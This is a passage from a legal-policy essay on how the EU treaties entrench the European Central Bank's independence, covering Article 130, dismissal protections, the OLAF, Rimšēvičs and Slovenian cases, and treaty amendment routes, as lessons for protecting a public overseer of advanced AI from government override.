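# European Central Bank independence in the EU treaties: its legal tests and its lessons for an AI overseer

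## What does it mean to write a central bank's independence into a treaty?

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the central bank for the euro, the currency of 21 of the European Union's 27 member states. Those 21 countries kept their national central banks when they gave up their own currencies, and these banks and the ECB together make up the Eurosystem. The Governing Council, which makes the main decisions, consists of the six members of the ECB's Executive Board and the governors of the euro area's national central banks. Unusually, no government or EU institution may give any of them instructions, and they may not ask for any. This protection is in Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties, and again in a protocol known as the ESCB Statute, which has treaty rank despite its name. (ESCB stands for European System of Central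 Banks, which is the ECB plus the national central banks of all EU countries.) The other main treaty, the Treaty on European Union (TEU), sets out how both treaties can be amended.

A central bank's power comes from the accounts that commercial banks hold with it. It sets the interest it pays on those balances and the interest it charges when it lends to banks. A bank that can earn, say, 2% at the central bank without risk has little reason to lend to a household for less, so the central bank's rate affects the rates on mortgages, business loans and government bonds. The central bank can also create money by crediting those accounts and use it to buy bonds, which tends to lower longer-term rates.

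Governments have reasons to want both powers for themselves. After a rate cut, spending and employment tend to rise sooner than prices do, so a government facing an election can take the credit and leave the inflation to its successor. Money creation is more tempting still. A central bank that lends to the treasury, or buys its debt directly, spares ministers the trouble of raising taxes or persuading investors. Lawyers call this monetary financing, and Article 123 TFEU prohibits it. The pressure is not a thing of the past, either. According to the Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), politicians in some countries were again pressing for rate cuts whatever the state of the economy, and the ECB's blog answered with research on 155 central banks over fifty years, in which the independent ones controlled inflation better. (The ECB is hardly a neutral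 party on this point.)

### The ladder of legal rank

A promise of independence gives little protection if the person it restrains can withdraw it. Its strength therefore depends on who can change the rule and how many people have to agree.

A decree, an order that a government or a single minister issues without a vote in parliament, is the weakest legal protection for a central bank's independence. The government can usually revoke it the same way, so the bank could lose its independence if ministers disliked its decisions.

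A legislature can amend or repeal an ordinary statute by its normal procedure. In Germany that takes a majority of the votes cast in the Bundestag, the elected chamber, while the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the federal states, can object and in some matters block the change. The difference between a statute and a decree is smaller than it looks, since in a parliamentary system the government normally commands the majority it needs. But the government has to act in public, and it may lose the support of some of its own members. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank and the model for the ECB, has rested since 1957 on such a statute, the *Bundesbank Act*, which parliament amended in December 1997 by a "Sixth Act".

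Constitutions are harder to change. Amending Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires the agreement of two thirds of the Bundestag's members and two thirds of the Bundesrat's votes, so in practice the government needs support from part of the opposition. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law protects a few principles, including democracy, from amendment by any majority. Other countries require a referendum or the consent of their regions. Placing a rule in a law that is harder to change than ordinary legislation is called entrenchment.

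All member states must agree to amend the EU treaties, and an amendment applies only after every one of them has ratified it, according to *Revision of EU treaties*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. A government that wants to put its central bank back under orders must therefore persuade 26 other governments and then get the change ratified in every country. Any country can block the change by refusing, and ratification may include a referendum.

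In many countries, including Germany, courts give an ordinary international treaty roughly the force of a statute. If parliament later passes a conflicting law, the country breaks its commitment to its treaty partners, but its own courts apply the new law. If the EU treaties worked this way, a national majority could pass a law overriding the national central bank's independence and accept some diplomatic embarrassment.

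Under the doctrine of primacy, EU law, including the treaties, prevails over conflicting national law. The treaties' own articles contain no such rule. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, derived it in 1964 in the case of Flaminio Costa, an Italian who had refused to pay his electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the power companies. The judges reasoned that the member states had limited their own sovereign rights and created a common legal order. They also reasoned that if each parliament could override that order with a later statute, the law would differ between countries and its obligations would bind only the states that still wished to be bound. In 1970 the Court claimed primacy over national constitutions as well. If a parliament passes an act that allows ministers to instruct the governor of the central bank, the country's own judges therefore have to set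 the act aside.

National constitutional courts accept most of this, with a reservation. In their view, EU law prevails because national parliaments agreed to the treaties, and only as far as they agreed. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took this line in the Maastricht case. According to its press office's summary of the *Judgment of 12 October 1993* (1993), acts of European bodies that go beyond the treaty are not binding in Germany, and German authorities may not apply them. Lawyers call such acts ultra vires, meaning beyond an institution's legal powers. The German court and the EU Court of Justice both claim to decide where the ECB's powers end, and no higher court can settle the disagreement between them.

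### How a case reaches the Court of Justice

One of the two main routes to the EU courts in Luxembourg is a direct action, which the claimant brings there without going through a national court. The European Commission can sue a member state that breaks the treaties, for instance by giving orders to its central bank. Under Article 263 TFEU, member states and the main EU institutions can ask the EU courts to annul an EU act, including an act of the ECB, and the ECB can bring such an action to defend its own prerogatives. This is much harder for private people, who must normally show that the act concerns them directly and individually. When a group of citizens challenged an ECB plan to buy government bonds, the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, declared their action inadmissible in 2013. Other opponents of the plan complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, partly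 because the German government had not brought an annulment action itself.

That litigation reached the Court of Justice by the other route, the reference for a preliminary ruling. A national judge who has to apply EU law in a pending case may put a question about it to the Court of Justice, and a court of last resort generally must. Murswiek, who represented one of the claimants, describes the sequence in *ECB, ECJ, Democracy, and the Federal Constitutional Court*. In January 2014 the German court suspended its proceedings and sent its questions to the Court of Justice, and it was to give final judgment only after the answer. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and alone may declare an EU act invalid, while the national court decides the dispute. The arrangement depends on the national court following the answer.

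### How independence entered the Maastricht Treaty

In June 1988 the European Community's heads of state or government, meeting in Hanover, asked a committee under Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, to propose stages towards economic and monetary union. The committee's membership probably decided much of the outcome in advance. It included all 12 of the Community's central bank governors (Enderlein and Rubio, *25 Years After the Delors Report*, 2014). According to *The Delors Report*, an account by CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, Delors had proposed the governors instead of the finance ministers, some of whom were hostile to the plan. The president of the Bundesbank gave his support on condition that the future European central bank would be independent.

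The Committee for the Study of Economic and Monetary Union's *Report on economic and monetary union in the European Community* (April 1989), usually known as the Delors Report, proposed a system of central banks committed to price stability. The system's governing council was to be independent of instructions from national governments and Community authorities, so its members were to have "appropriate security of tenure". In return, the system would submit an annual report to the European Parliament and the European Council, and its chairman could be invited to appear before them. The committee also wanted binding budget rules that would deny governments direct central bank credit but allow the central banks to trade government bonds on the open market. Much of the later litigation about the ECB concerns the difference between the two.

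The committee argued that a new treaty was needed because the existing Treaty of Rome gave the Community no power to run a single monetary policy, and only a treaty change could transfer that power from the member states. Protecting independence from future parliaments was not one of its arguments for the treaty. The unusual strength of the ECB's position is therefore partly a by-product of needing a treaty to create an institution common to twelve states. Whatever the negotiators wrote into that treaty became very hard to remove.

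The governors all supported independence, but several political leaders did not, above all in France and Britain. The Banque de France was less independent than the Bundesbank. The German position prevailed in the Maastricht Treaty, which provided for an independent ECB with price stability as its primary objective. The member states signed the treaty on 7 February 1992, and it entered into force on 1 November 1993.

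German legislators then attached their own conditions. On 2 December 1992 the Bundestag approved the treaty by 543 of 568 votes and passed a resolution, which the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 31 March 1998* (1998) reproduces in English. The members welcomed the guarantee of the ECB's independence, demanded a strict reading of the economic entry criteria, and insisted that the new currency be as stable as the German mark. They also reserved the right to vote before the final stage of monetary union. Independence became an entry test for the other countries too, because each had to bring its central bank legislation into line with the treaty before it could adopt the euro. The same order records that in 1998 the Commission recommended eleven countries for membership and left out Sweden because its central bank law did not comply.

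Germany wrote the most durable of its conditions into its constitution. Article 88 of the Basic Law had previously dealt only with the Bundesbank. A second sentence, in force from 25 December 1992, allows the transfer of the Bundesbank's tasks and powers to the European Central Bank, and describes the ECB as independent and committed to the overriding aim of price stability. The treaties and the German constitution therefore both protect the ECB's independence. Even if every other member state agreed to subordinate the ECB to politicians, Germany would probably have to amend Article 88 before it could agree too.

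### The 1993 ruling: an exception to democratic control

Before Germany could ratify the treaty, several citizens complained to the German Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) that it made their right to vote meaningless by moving too many decisions out of the Bundestag's reach. The court rejected the challenge on 12 October 1993 and allowed ratification to proceed. In the judgment, *BVerfGE 89, 155* (1993), the judges begin the two paragraphs on the ECB by conceding much to the complainants. They wrote that where the ECB is independent, the influence of the Bundestag, and so of the voters, has almost entirely gone. Monetary policy shapes public finances and every policy that depends on them, yet no legislature can now control it without a treaty amendment. The judges accepted that this restriction affects the principle of democracy.

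The judges still upheld the bank's independence, on two grounds. The formal ground was that the legislature had amended Article 88 of the constitution to permit an independent ECB, which the court regarded as a modification of democracy that Article 79(3) allows. The substantive ground was that politicians are badly placed to protect the value of money, because they depend on the money supply for their own room to act and need short-term approval. The judges reasoned that an independent bank is more likely to keep the currency sound, and with it the basis on which parliaments budget and private people plan. They cited German experience and scholarly opinion, but no particular study at this point in the judgment. A reader who doubts that independence lowers inflation will find the second ground much weaker than the first.

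They also read the constitutional amendment as covering only the monetary union, and held that the arrangement could not be carried over to other fields of policy. A speech that the ECB published in 2017 makes a similar point, describing central bank independence as "an exception in a democracy" that should be read narrowly and not extended to new tasks unless accountability grows with them. Anyone who wants to copy the ECB's design for a different kind of public body has to deal with this objection, at least in Germany.

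### Independence and national security

The Delors Report and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court were concerned with much the same threat to independence, a politician who wants low interest rates or re-election. Neither paid much attention to national security. The report expected internal and external security to remain a matter for the member states even after monetary union was complete. Yet a government that believes its country is in danger has a far stronger case for overriding an independent body than a government that is behind in the polls. It can cite urgency and secret information, judges are often reluctant to second-guess it, and even a two-thirds majority may form quickly in wartime.

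A security-driven override here means that a government instructs, bypasses, suspends or abolishes an overseer on grounds of national security. An overseer of advanced AI, meaning a public body with power to inspect, restrict or stop the development or use of such systems, would be an obvious target because governments regard those systems as military and economic assets. The question is whether such a body would withstand an override better if its independence rested on a treaty or constitution rather than an ordinary statute.

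## What does Article 130 forbid, and how could it be changed?

Article 130 TFEU forbids the ECB, the national central banks and the members of their decision-making bodies to "seek or take instructions" from EU institutions, the government of any member state or any other body (*Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2020). The EU institutions and the governments also undertake to respect this principle and "not to seek to influence" those members as they perform their tasks.

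The ban covers individuals as well as institutions, so a finance minister may not give orders to the central bank or, privately, to its governor. It also applies in the six EU countries that have not adopted the euro. Article 42 of the *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (EUR-Lex, 2016) exempts those countries from many of the Statute's provisions, but not from Article 7, which repeats Article 130 almost word for word.

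Article 130 forbids central bankers to seek instructions as well as to take them, so a governor may not ask a minister which interest rate would be welcome and then adopt it as if by free choice. The words "any other body" presumably extend the ban to parliaments, political parties, commercial banks and foreign governments, though the treaty does not list them.

As written, the politicians' promise is broader than the ban on instructions, since a minister can try to influence a governor without ordering anything. But only EU bodies and national governments make the promise, so a national parliament that passes a resolution demanding lower interest rates does not obviously break it.

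Read literally, the promise would bar a finance minister from complaining about interest rates in a newspaper interview. The drafters can hardly have meant that, because the treaties themselves let politicians put their views to the ECB. The president of the Council, in which national ministers meet, may attend the Governing Council without a vote and may submit a motion. A member of the Commission may attend too, and the European Parliament debates the ECB's annual report and questions its president. Francis Jacobs, an Advocate General (a member of the Court of Justice who publishes an independent opinion before the judges decide), tried to reconcile these contacts with the promise. *Court of Justice Oversight Over the European Central Bank* (Goebel, 2005) reports his conclusion that the treaty prohibits only "undue" influence, meaning influence liable to undermine the ECB's ability to do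 its job with a view to price stability. This test would allow a public complaint about rates but not a private threat, and many cases between the two are less clear.

The opening words of Article 130 also limit its protection to the powers and tasks that the treaties and the ESCB Statute confer on central bankers. Many national central banks have other tasks, such as consumer protection. Article 14.4 of the Statute permits this unless the Governing Council finds, by two thirds of the votes cast, that the extra work interferes with the ESCB's objectives and tasks. National central banks do this work on their own responsibility, and it does not count as a function of the ESCB. A government that gives its central bank instructions about consumer protection is therefore probably not breaching Article 130.

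### Tenure, finances and the ban on lending to governments

A ban on instructions would achieve little if a government could dismiss central bankers who displeased it or cut off their funding. Article 11 of the Statute governs the dismissal of the six members of the ECB's Executive Board. The European Council, made up mainly of the national leaders, appoints them by qualified majority for a single eight-year term. Members therefore do not need to please governments to be reappointed, although they may still hope for a good job at home afterwards.

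Only the Court of Justice can remove a member early. It may do so if the member no longer fulfils the conditions for the job or has committed serious misconduct, and only the Governing Council or the Executive Board may ask it to. Many countries have for-cause removal, a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated reasons such as misconduct. Under such rules it is often a minister who decides whether the reason exists. At the ECB a government cannot even start the procedure. (National governors, whom their own countries appoint, have terms of at least five years and similar grounds for dismissal.)

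Pay is another means of pressure, and politicians have a small part in setting it. The Governing Council fixes the Executive Board's salaries and pensions on a proposal from a committee of six, three of whom the Council of the EU appoints. The Board members have no vote on the matter.

Article 282 TFEU gives the ECB legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The article also makes the bank independent in exercising its powers and managing its finances. Its money comes from its own operations and from the national central banks, which are its only shareholders. The Statute set its capital at €5 billion and required the national banks to supply foreign reserves worth up to €50 billion more. The Governing Council may keep up to a fifth of each year's net profit as a reserve, and the rest goes to the shareholders. No parliament votes on an annual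 budget for the ECB, so none can punish the bank by cutting its budget. The Council of the EU does, however, approve the outside auditors and set the limits within which the bank can raise its capital.

Article 130 bars ministers from ordering a central bank to lend to the treasury. Article 123 adds to this protection by banning the loan itself, even if the central bank's governor is willing to make it. The ban, which Article 21 of the Statute repeats, covers overdrafts and all other credit to EU bodies, central, regional and local governments, public bodies and publicly owned companies. Central banks also may not buy debt directly from any of them. State-owned commercial banks are an exception and may borrow from the central bank on the same terms as private ones.

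The ban serves budget policy as much as independence, because it leaves a government dependent on investors, who usually charge higher interest if they doubt that it will repay. It also helps the central bank, because a governor under pressure from a prime minister can reply that the law leaves no choice, which is easier than defending a refusal as their own decision. However, Article 123 forbids only direct purchases. Article 18 of the Statute expressly allows central banks to buy and sell securities in the financial markets, which include government bonds that investors already own.

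### The OLAF case

In Commission v ECB, usually known as the OLAF case after the EU's anti-fraud office, the Court of Justice had to decide how far this independence goes. In March 1999 the entire European Commission resigned after a committee of independent experts reported favouritism and financial misconduct. The next month the Commission created OLAF. In May the Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation that gave OLAF's investigators immediate and unannounced access to the premises and information of every body set up by the treaties. In October the ECB decided that its own internal audit department would investigate fraud at the bank, overseen by a committee of three independent outsiders. In January 2000 the Commission asked the Court to annul that decision, with the support of the Netherlands, the Parliament and the Council.

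The ECB argued that the regulation did not apply to it, partly because it had its own legal personality, decision-making bodies and budget. Goebel traces this argument to two legal scholars, Chiara Zilioli and Martin Selmayr, who had described the ECB as a new supranational organisation associated with the European Community but independent of it. Zilioli was also one of the bank's representatives in the case. The ECB's other main argument was that OLAF belonged to the Commission's administration, so the mere threat of an investigation might put pressure on the people who set interest rates. It conceded that the likelihood of this was "extremely small", but said that nervous financial markets might react to the appearance of influence.

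The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in its *Judgment of the Court of 10 July 2003* (2003). It accepted that the treaty's drafters clearly wanted the ECB to carry out its tasks independently, and it described what is now Article 130 as shielding the bank from all political pressure for that purpose. It also read the politicians' undertaking not to seek influence as a prohibition. But it held that this independence does not separate the ECB from the Community or exempt it from every rule of Community law. The treaty gives members of the Commission a guarantee in quite similar words, and it lets the legislature adopt some laws about the ECB. The bank had also not shown how fraud investigations would weaken its ability to perform its tasks. The Court annulled the ECB's decision and, according to the Court's *The Court annuls decisions of the European Central Bank (ECB)* (2003), also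 annulled a similar decision by the European Investment Bank.

Lawyers call this view of independence functional, because independence extends as far as the ECB's tasks require. The ECB accepted this view with little protest. In *Judgement of the European Court of Justice on OLAF case* (2003), published three weeks later, the bank promised to adapt its rules and noted that the judges had allowed for some confidentiality.

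The facts made the case fairly easy for the Commission to win. OLAF's director may not take instructions from the Commission, an investigation requires sufficiently serious suspicions, and the ECB could write its own rules for OLAF's visits so long as it justified any restrictions. A regulation that sent finance ministry officials to search the ECB's files without any suspicion would have been much harder to defend. Still, under the judgment, a legislature could put pressure on an independent body through a law that applies to everyone, such as one on secrecy, and the body would have to show that the law harms its work. This could be a serious difficulty for an overseer of AI, since secrecy laws matter far more to its work than fraud investigations do to setting interest rates.

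### Independence as a bank supervisor

Since November 2014 the ECB has also supervised the euro area's largest banks. It checks that they hold enough capital, and it can withdraw their licences. The treaty did not assign this job to the ECB directly, but Article 127(6) TFEU allows the Council to give it specific supervisory tasks by a unanimous vote, after consulting the Parliament and the ECB. The Council did so in Regulation 1024/2013, which set up the Single Supervisory Mechanism. Article 19 of that regulation requires the ECB and the national supervisors to act independently, and forbids members of the ECB's Supervisory Board from seeking or taking instructions.

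It is debatable whether Article 130 also protects the ECB's supervisory work. The article covers powers conferred by the treaties and the Statute, whereas the supervisory tasks come from a regulation. The ECB can reply that the regulation is based on a treaty article, and that Article 282 makes it independent in the exercise of its powers without limiting this to powers conferred by the treaties and the Statute. In his OLAF opinion, Jacobs took the treaty guarantee to cover only the conduct of monetary policy, but he was writing a decade before the ECB became a supervisor.

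Nika (2020), in *The ECB's Independence and the Principle of Separation*, finds that the regulation gives the ECB a high level of independence as a supervisor. But Nika argues that the current rules put the bank's overall independence at risk, and pays particular attention to the principle that it should keep monetary policy and supervision separate.

Governments could weaken Article 19 more easily than Article 130, because every minister in the Council would have to agree but no national parliament would have to ratify the change. An AI overseer might face the same problem, because its founders could not foresee everything it would have to oversee. If a later law gave it new tasks, its independence in those tasks might depend on that law, even though its original powers rested on a treaty.

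### The routes of amendment

Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out the ordinary revision procedure. A national government, the European Parliament or the Commission can propose an amendment, and the European Council decides by simple majority whether to examine it. A convention of parliamentarians and representatives of the national leaders and the Commission then discusses the proposal, unless the European Council and the Parliament agree that the change is too small to need a convention. A conference of governments then settles the text by common accord, and every member state has to ratify it.

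If the amendment concerns institutional changes in the monetary area, the ECB has a right to give its opinion but no veto. If four fifths of the states (22 of 27) have ratified after two years and others are having difficulty ratifying, the matter returns to the European Council. The leaders can look for a compromise, but they cannot put the amendment into force until the remaining states ratify it.

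Article 48(6) TEU provides a simplified procedure for changing Part Three of the TFEU, which contains the EU's internal policies. It requires no convention or conference, but the leaders must still agree unanimously, each country must approve the decision under its own constitution, and the change may not extend the EU's powers. In March 2011 the European Council used this procedure to add a paragraph on a permanent rescue fund for euro countries, and the paragraph took effect only in May 2013.

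Articles 123 and 130 are both in Part Three, so they can be amended by the simplified procedure. Article 282, which is in Part Six, and the ESCB Statute, which is a protocol, cannot. Protocols are an integral part of the treaties under Article 51 TEU (reproduced by Monckton Chambers, a set of London barristers, 2016), but they do not belong to Part Three. If the leaders deleted Article 130 by the simplified procedure, its near-copy in Article 7 of the Statute would remain, as would the ECB's independence under Article 282. Removing the protection altogether would require the ordinary procedure.

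Some of the Statute is much easier to change. Under Article 129(3) TFEU, the Parliament and the Council may amend sixteen of its provisions through the ordinary legislative procedure, which they use to pass most EU laws. Either the Commission proposes the change and the Parliament and the Council must consult the ECB before deciding, or the ECB recommends it by a unanimous decision of its Governing Council. Most of the sixteen provisions cover technical matters such as statistics, accounts and payment systems.

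| Rule | How to change it | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 123 and 130 TFEU | Ordinary or simplified revision | All member states, each with national approval |
| Article 282 TFEU; Articles 7, 11 and 21 of the Statute | Ordinary revision | All member states, each with national ratification |
| Article 10.2 of the Statute (voting in the Governing Council) | Special decision of the European Council | All national leaders, then each country by national approval |
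| The sixteen Statute provisions in Article 129(3) TFEU | Ordinary legislative procedure | The European Parliament and a qualified majority of the Council |
| Article 19 of Regulation 1024/2013 | New Council regulation under Article 127(6) TFEU | All ministers in the Council |

Two of the sixteen could matter a good deal in a conflict. Article 18 allows central banks to trade securities and to lend against collateral. The legislature could take away one of the ECB's instruments by narrowing this article, without changing the wording on independence. Article 33.1(a) lets the Governing Council put up to 20% of the ECB's net profit into a reserve, and a lower ceiling would leave the bank with less to absorb losses. The Court of Justice would presumably strike down an amendment that made Article 130 meaningless. But after the OLAF judgment, the ECB could not count on winning merely because a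 law was inconvenient.

The regulation on supervision could also lose some of its protection. Under Article 48(7) TEU, the European Council can agree unanimously that the Council will decide by qualified majority in an area that now requires unanimity. A majority of the European Parliament's members must consent, and any national parliament can block the change within six months. If the change went through for bank supervision, the Council could later amend Article 19 of the regulation without every government's support. The European Council cannot use this procedure to rewrite Article 130, because the procedure changes only how the EU makes laws.

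A government that could not persuade the others to change Article 130 could lawfully escape it only by leaving the EU under Article 50 TEU. Only national law would then protect its central bank's independence.

### How hard is unanimity?

A small calculation gives some idea of the obstacle. Suppose that each of the 27 member states agrees to an amendment with probability 0.9, and that no state's decision has any bearing on another's. The probability that all of them agree is

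$$0.9^{27} \approx 0.058,$$

or about 6%. An amendment that is very popular in every capital would still fail about sixteen times out of seventeen.

Most EU laws need only a qualified majority. When the Council acts on a Commission proposal, that means 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Under the same assumptions, fewer than one attempt in a million would fail to win 15 states. The population condition would fail more often, since a few large countries can block a law together, but the chance of approval would still be far higher than 6%.

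However, the assumption that states decide independently is unrealistic. Governments negotiate with one another, trade concessions across subjects and pressure holdouts. They also read the same news. Suppose that half of all proposals arrive during a common crisis, when each state agrees with probability 0.99, and the other half arrive in normal times, when each agrees with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but all 27 now agree in about 76% of the crisis cases and 0.3% of the others, or roughly 38% overall. These hypothetical numbers show only that the strength of a unanimity rule depends heavily on whether the states' reasons for refusing are separate or shared.

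A country's refusal need not be final either. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and approved it the following year, after their government had obtained exemptions, and Irish voters did much the same with the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and 2009. But the proposed European constitution was abandoned after French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. Counting each country as one decision also overstates an amendment's chances, because in many countries a parliament, a constitutional court and sometimes the voters can each stop it.

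A common crisis such as war might lead 27 governments to agree quickly on an amendment, although a war that threatened some much more than others could just as well divide them. Even if they all agreed, ratification would take time. The 2011 amendment was short and had every leader's support, and it still took more than two years. A government that wanted its central bank's help in an emergency could hardly wait that long, so it would probably look for a way around Articles 123 and 130 before trying to amend them.

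## How are national central bank governors protected from their own governments?

A government that wants to influence the ECB and cannot change the treaties will probably start with the governor of its own central bank. Of the 27 members of the ECB's Governing Council, 21 are governors of national central banks, whom their countries choose under national law. The national parliament can amend the statute a governor works under, and national police can search the governor's office. Yet on the Governing Council, the governors are supposed to decide for the euro area as a whole. The ECB's *Convergence Report, June 2026* (2026) points out, citing a 2021 Court of Justice ruling, that they do not sit there as representatives of their countries.

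A government that controlled its governor would gain at most one vote in 21, because the governors share 15 rotating votes and the six Executive Board members have one each. It might gain more from hearing about confidential discussions, or from influencing the national central bank, because the ECB carries out most of its lending and bond purchases through these banks. In countries outside the euro, the governor and colleagues set the national interest rate, so governments there have a stronger temptation to control them.

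### Two grounds for dismissal

Article 14.2 of the ESCB Statute requires every member state to give its central bank governor a term of at least five years. A country may dismiss the governor early only if the governor no longer fulfils the conditions for performing the job or has committed serious misconduct. Disagreement over interest rates is not a ground for dismissal. The governor can challenge a dismissal before the Court of Justice within two months, and the ECB's Governing Council can do so even if the governor does not.

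National central bank governors have weaker protection than members of the ECB's Executive Board, who stay in office until the Court of Justice has decided whether to remove them. National authorities can dismiss a governor before the Court reviews the decision, so a governor may spend many months out of office before winning the case.

The ECB reads Article 14.2 broadly. It treats the two grounds for dismissal as concepts of EU law, so a parliament cannot widen "serious misconduct" by redefining it in a national statute. A compulsory retirement age may not cut short a governor's minimum five-year term. Changes to a governor's pay should as a rule apply only to future appointments, because a pay cut can serve as a threat. Deputy governors and other members of a national bank's decision-making bodies should have similar security under Article 130 if they work on the ESCB's tasks, but they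 must take complaints to a national court. A governor can still choose to leave before the term ends, as the Bank of France's governor did.

Article 131 TFEU also requires each member state to make its legislation, including the statute of its central bank, compatible with the treaties and the ESCB Statute. Under the doctrine of primacy, judges would have to ignore a conflicting provision, but the ECB insists that states must still remove it. That seems sensible, because a governor who reads in the national statute that parliament may dismiss them for poor results might give way long before a case reaches a judge.

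### The suspension of Latvia's governor

In February 2018 Latvia's Corruption Prevention and Combating Bureau detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, who had run the Bank of Latvia since 2001, on suspicion of bribery. It released him two days later but barred him from "decision-making, control and monitoring duties" at the bank (Costa 2019, EU Law Analysis blog) while the investigation continued. The ban had no end date, but Rimšēvičs formally remained governor.

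The ban also left Latvia without a vote at the ECB's policy meetings, Reuters reported. Members of the Governing Council must vote in person, and only the member can appoint an alternate for a long absence. The ban prevented Rimšēvičs from doing so. He and the ECB each sued Latvia under Article 14.2, which nobody had used before. In July 2018 the president of the Court of Justice ordered Latvia, as an interim measure, to let Rimšēvičs name an alternate. Latvia could then vote again, but Rimšēvičs remained barred from his office.

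On 26 February 2019, the Court of Justice ruled that even a temporary ban relieves a governor from office, according to The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* (2019). Latvia had mainly argued that it had not dismissed anyone, and that a temporary ban during a criminal inquiry was a matter for national criminal law, outside the Court's jurisdiction. The judges reasoned that a suspension can put more pressure on a governor than a dismissal, because the authorities can lift it at any time if the governor's behaviour pleases them. If Article 14.2 covered only permanent removals, a government could avoid it by repeatedly suspending a governor. The judges said they were not deciding whether Rimšēvičs was guilty, and the investigation could continue.

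The Court required Latvia to show "sufficient indications" of misconduct serious enough to justify the ban. Requiring a criminal conviction would have defeated the purpose of a provisional suspension, which is to act before the trial. The standard for a permanent dismissal over corruption is presumably higher. A commentary on the ruling, *ECJ annuls a national measure against an independent central banker*, mentions an independent court's judgment or incontrovertible evidence.

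Latvia failed even the easier test. It gave no evidence of bribery in its written pleadings and promised at the hearing to send some, but the judges found nothing in the documents it sent to support the accusations. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore annulled the decision insofar as it kept Rimšēvičs from his duties, according to its press release. He returned to work and left when his term ended in December 2019.

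Lawyers found the annulment more surprising than the result. The Court of Justice normally annuls only acts of EU bodies. If a national measure breaks EU law, the Court can declare the breach, which the state must then end. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General in the case, also thought that Latvia had produced no evidence, but in the *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 19 December 2018* she proposed declaring a breach. The judges instead annulled a national decision for the first time.

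The judges had some support in the text. Article 14.2 uses almost the same grounds and the same two-month deadline as Article 263 TFEU, the provision for annulling EU acts. The judges also relied on the governor's dual position, since a state appoints and can dismiss a governor who sits on the main decision-making body of an EU institution. A declaration alone would have kept Rimšēvičs out of office until Latvia chose to comply.

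### Immunity and conviction

The criminal case continued in Latvia, where prosecutors accused Rimšēvičs of taking a paid trip and money for helping a Latvian bank in its dealings with the financial supervisor. The trial court in Riga then asked the Court of Justice whether a governor has immunity. A protocol to the EU treaties shields EU officials and members of the ECB's decision-making bodies from legal proceedings over what they do in their official capacity.

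In case C-3/20, decided on 30 November 2021, the Court held that governors have this immunity, even after they leave office, but only for their acts as members of an ECB body. A prosecutor could therefore not charge a governor over a vote on interest rates unless the ECB waived the immunity. Taking bribes is never part of a governor's ECB duties. If conduct clearly falls outside those duties, the national authorities may proceed without asking anyone, but if they are in doubt, they must consult the ECB. Immunity does not stop them from investigating and collecting evidence.

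On 20 December 2023 the trial court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery. It sentenced him to six years in prison and barred him from public office for five more (Central Banking's *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*). The businessman Māris Martinsons received five years. Both men denied guilt, and the verdict could be appealed to the Riga Regional Court (The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president*, 2023). Rimšēvičs told reporters he would appeal (Baltic News' *Rimsevics case was a major reputational blow for central bank and Latvia*).

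If the conviction is right, the Court of Justice returned a corrupt governor to office for ten months. That does not show that its test was too strict, because Latvia had to produce only some evidence for its suspicion, and since it later persuaded a trial court, it probably had some to show in 2018. Its investigators may have wanted to keep their evidence from the suspect. But if the Court accepted a government's word in such cases, it would not protect any governor, because any government can open an inquiry.

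A government that suspended its governor on national security grounds, for example as a suspected foreign agent, would have a better argument for withholding its evidence from the judges than Latvia had in its bribery case. Under Article 346 TFEU, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Latvian ruling suggests that the government would lose for lack of evidence, but it is hard to say whether the ruling or Article 346 would prevail.

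### Searches and compensation claims in Slovenia

A government can also put pressure on a central bank without threatening the governor's job. Two Slovenian cases from a 2013 banking crisis concern the central bank's documents and its money. Slovenia's central bank had ordered several commercial banks to cancel their shares and some of their bonds as part of a rescue, and many small savers lost their investments.

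In July 2016 Slovenian police searched the country's central bank with a warrant from a national court, because they suspected its officials of abusing their powers in the rescue. They took paper files, the governor's emails and the contents of his computers. The ECB protested that some of this material belonged to its archives, which are inviolable under the protocol on privileges and immunities. Slovenia replied that the police had taken the documents from a national institution in a national investigation.

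The European Commission sued, and the Court of Justice ruled against Slovenia in December 2020 (case C-316/19). The Court held that the ECB's archives include any document in a national central bank's possession that relates to the ESCB's tasks, whoever wrote it. The police should have obtained the ECB's agreement before taking such documents or, failing that, the Court's permission. Slovenia also breached its duty of cooperation by not working with the ECB afterwards to identify which documents were protected. Under the ruling, national investigators can still ask for the evidence they need, but an institution outside the country has a say before they take it.

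The second case, C-45/21, was about compensation for the savers. Slovenia's Constitutional Court had criticised the lack of a proper remedy for them, and in 2019 parliament passed a law that made the central bank pay. Small investors with low incomes could claim a lump sum even if the bank had made no mistake. Others could claim damages unless the bank showed that it had acted with due care. The money was to come first from the bank's profits since the start of 2019, then from up to half of its general reserves, and finally from a state loan. The bank challenged the law before the Constitutional Court, which suspended the law and referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

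In September 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the lump sums were monetary financing, because parliament had decided to compensate these people and the central bank was paying for it. Article 123 does allow a central bank to be made to pay damages for its own wrongdoing, but only if it seriously breached its duty of care. Even then, Article 130 forbids a state to impose damages so large that the bank can no longer do its work for the ESCB independently. A bank that has no reserves and must negotiate a loan from the finance ministry would find it hard to refuse the minister's other requests.

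The ECB had lost the OLAF case because it could not explain how anti-fraud investigations would harm its work, whereas Slovenia's central bank could point to the effect on its balance sheet. The two rulings suggest that an independent body can successfully challenge a general law if the harm is concrete, and a financial loss is easier to prove than a feeling of intimidation.

### Opinions and convergence reports

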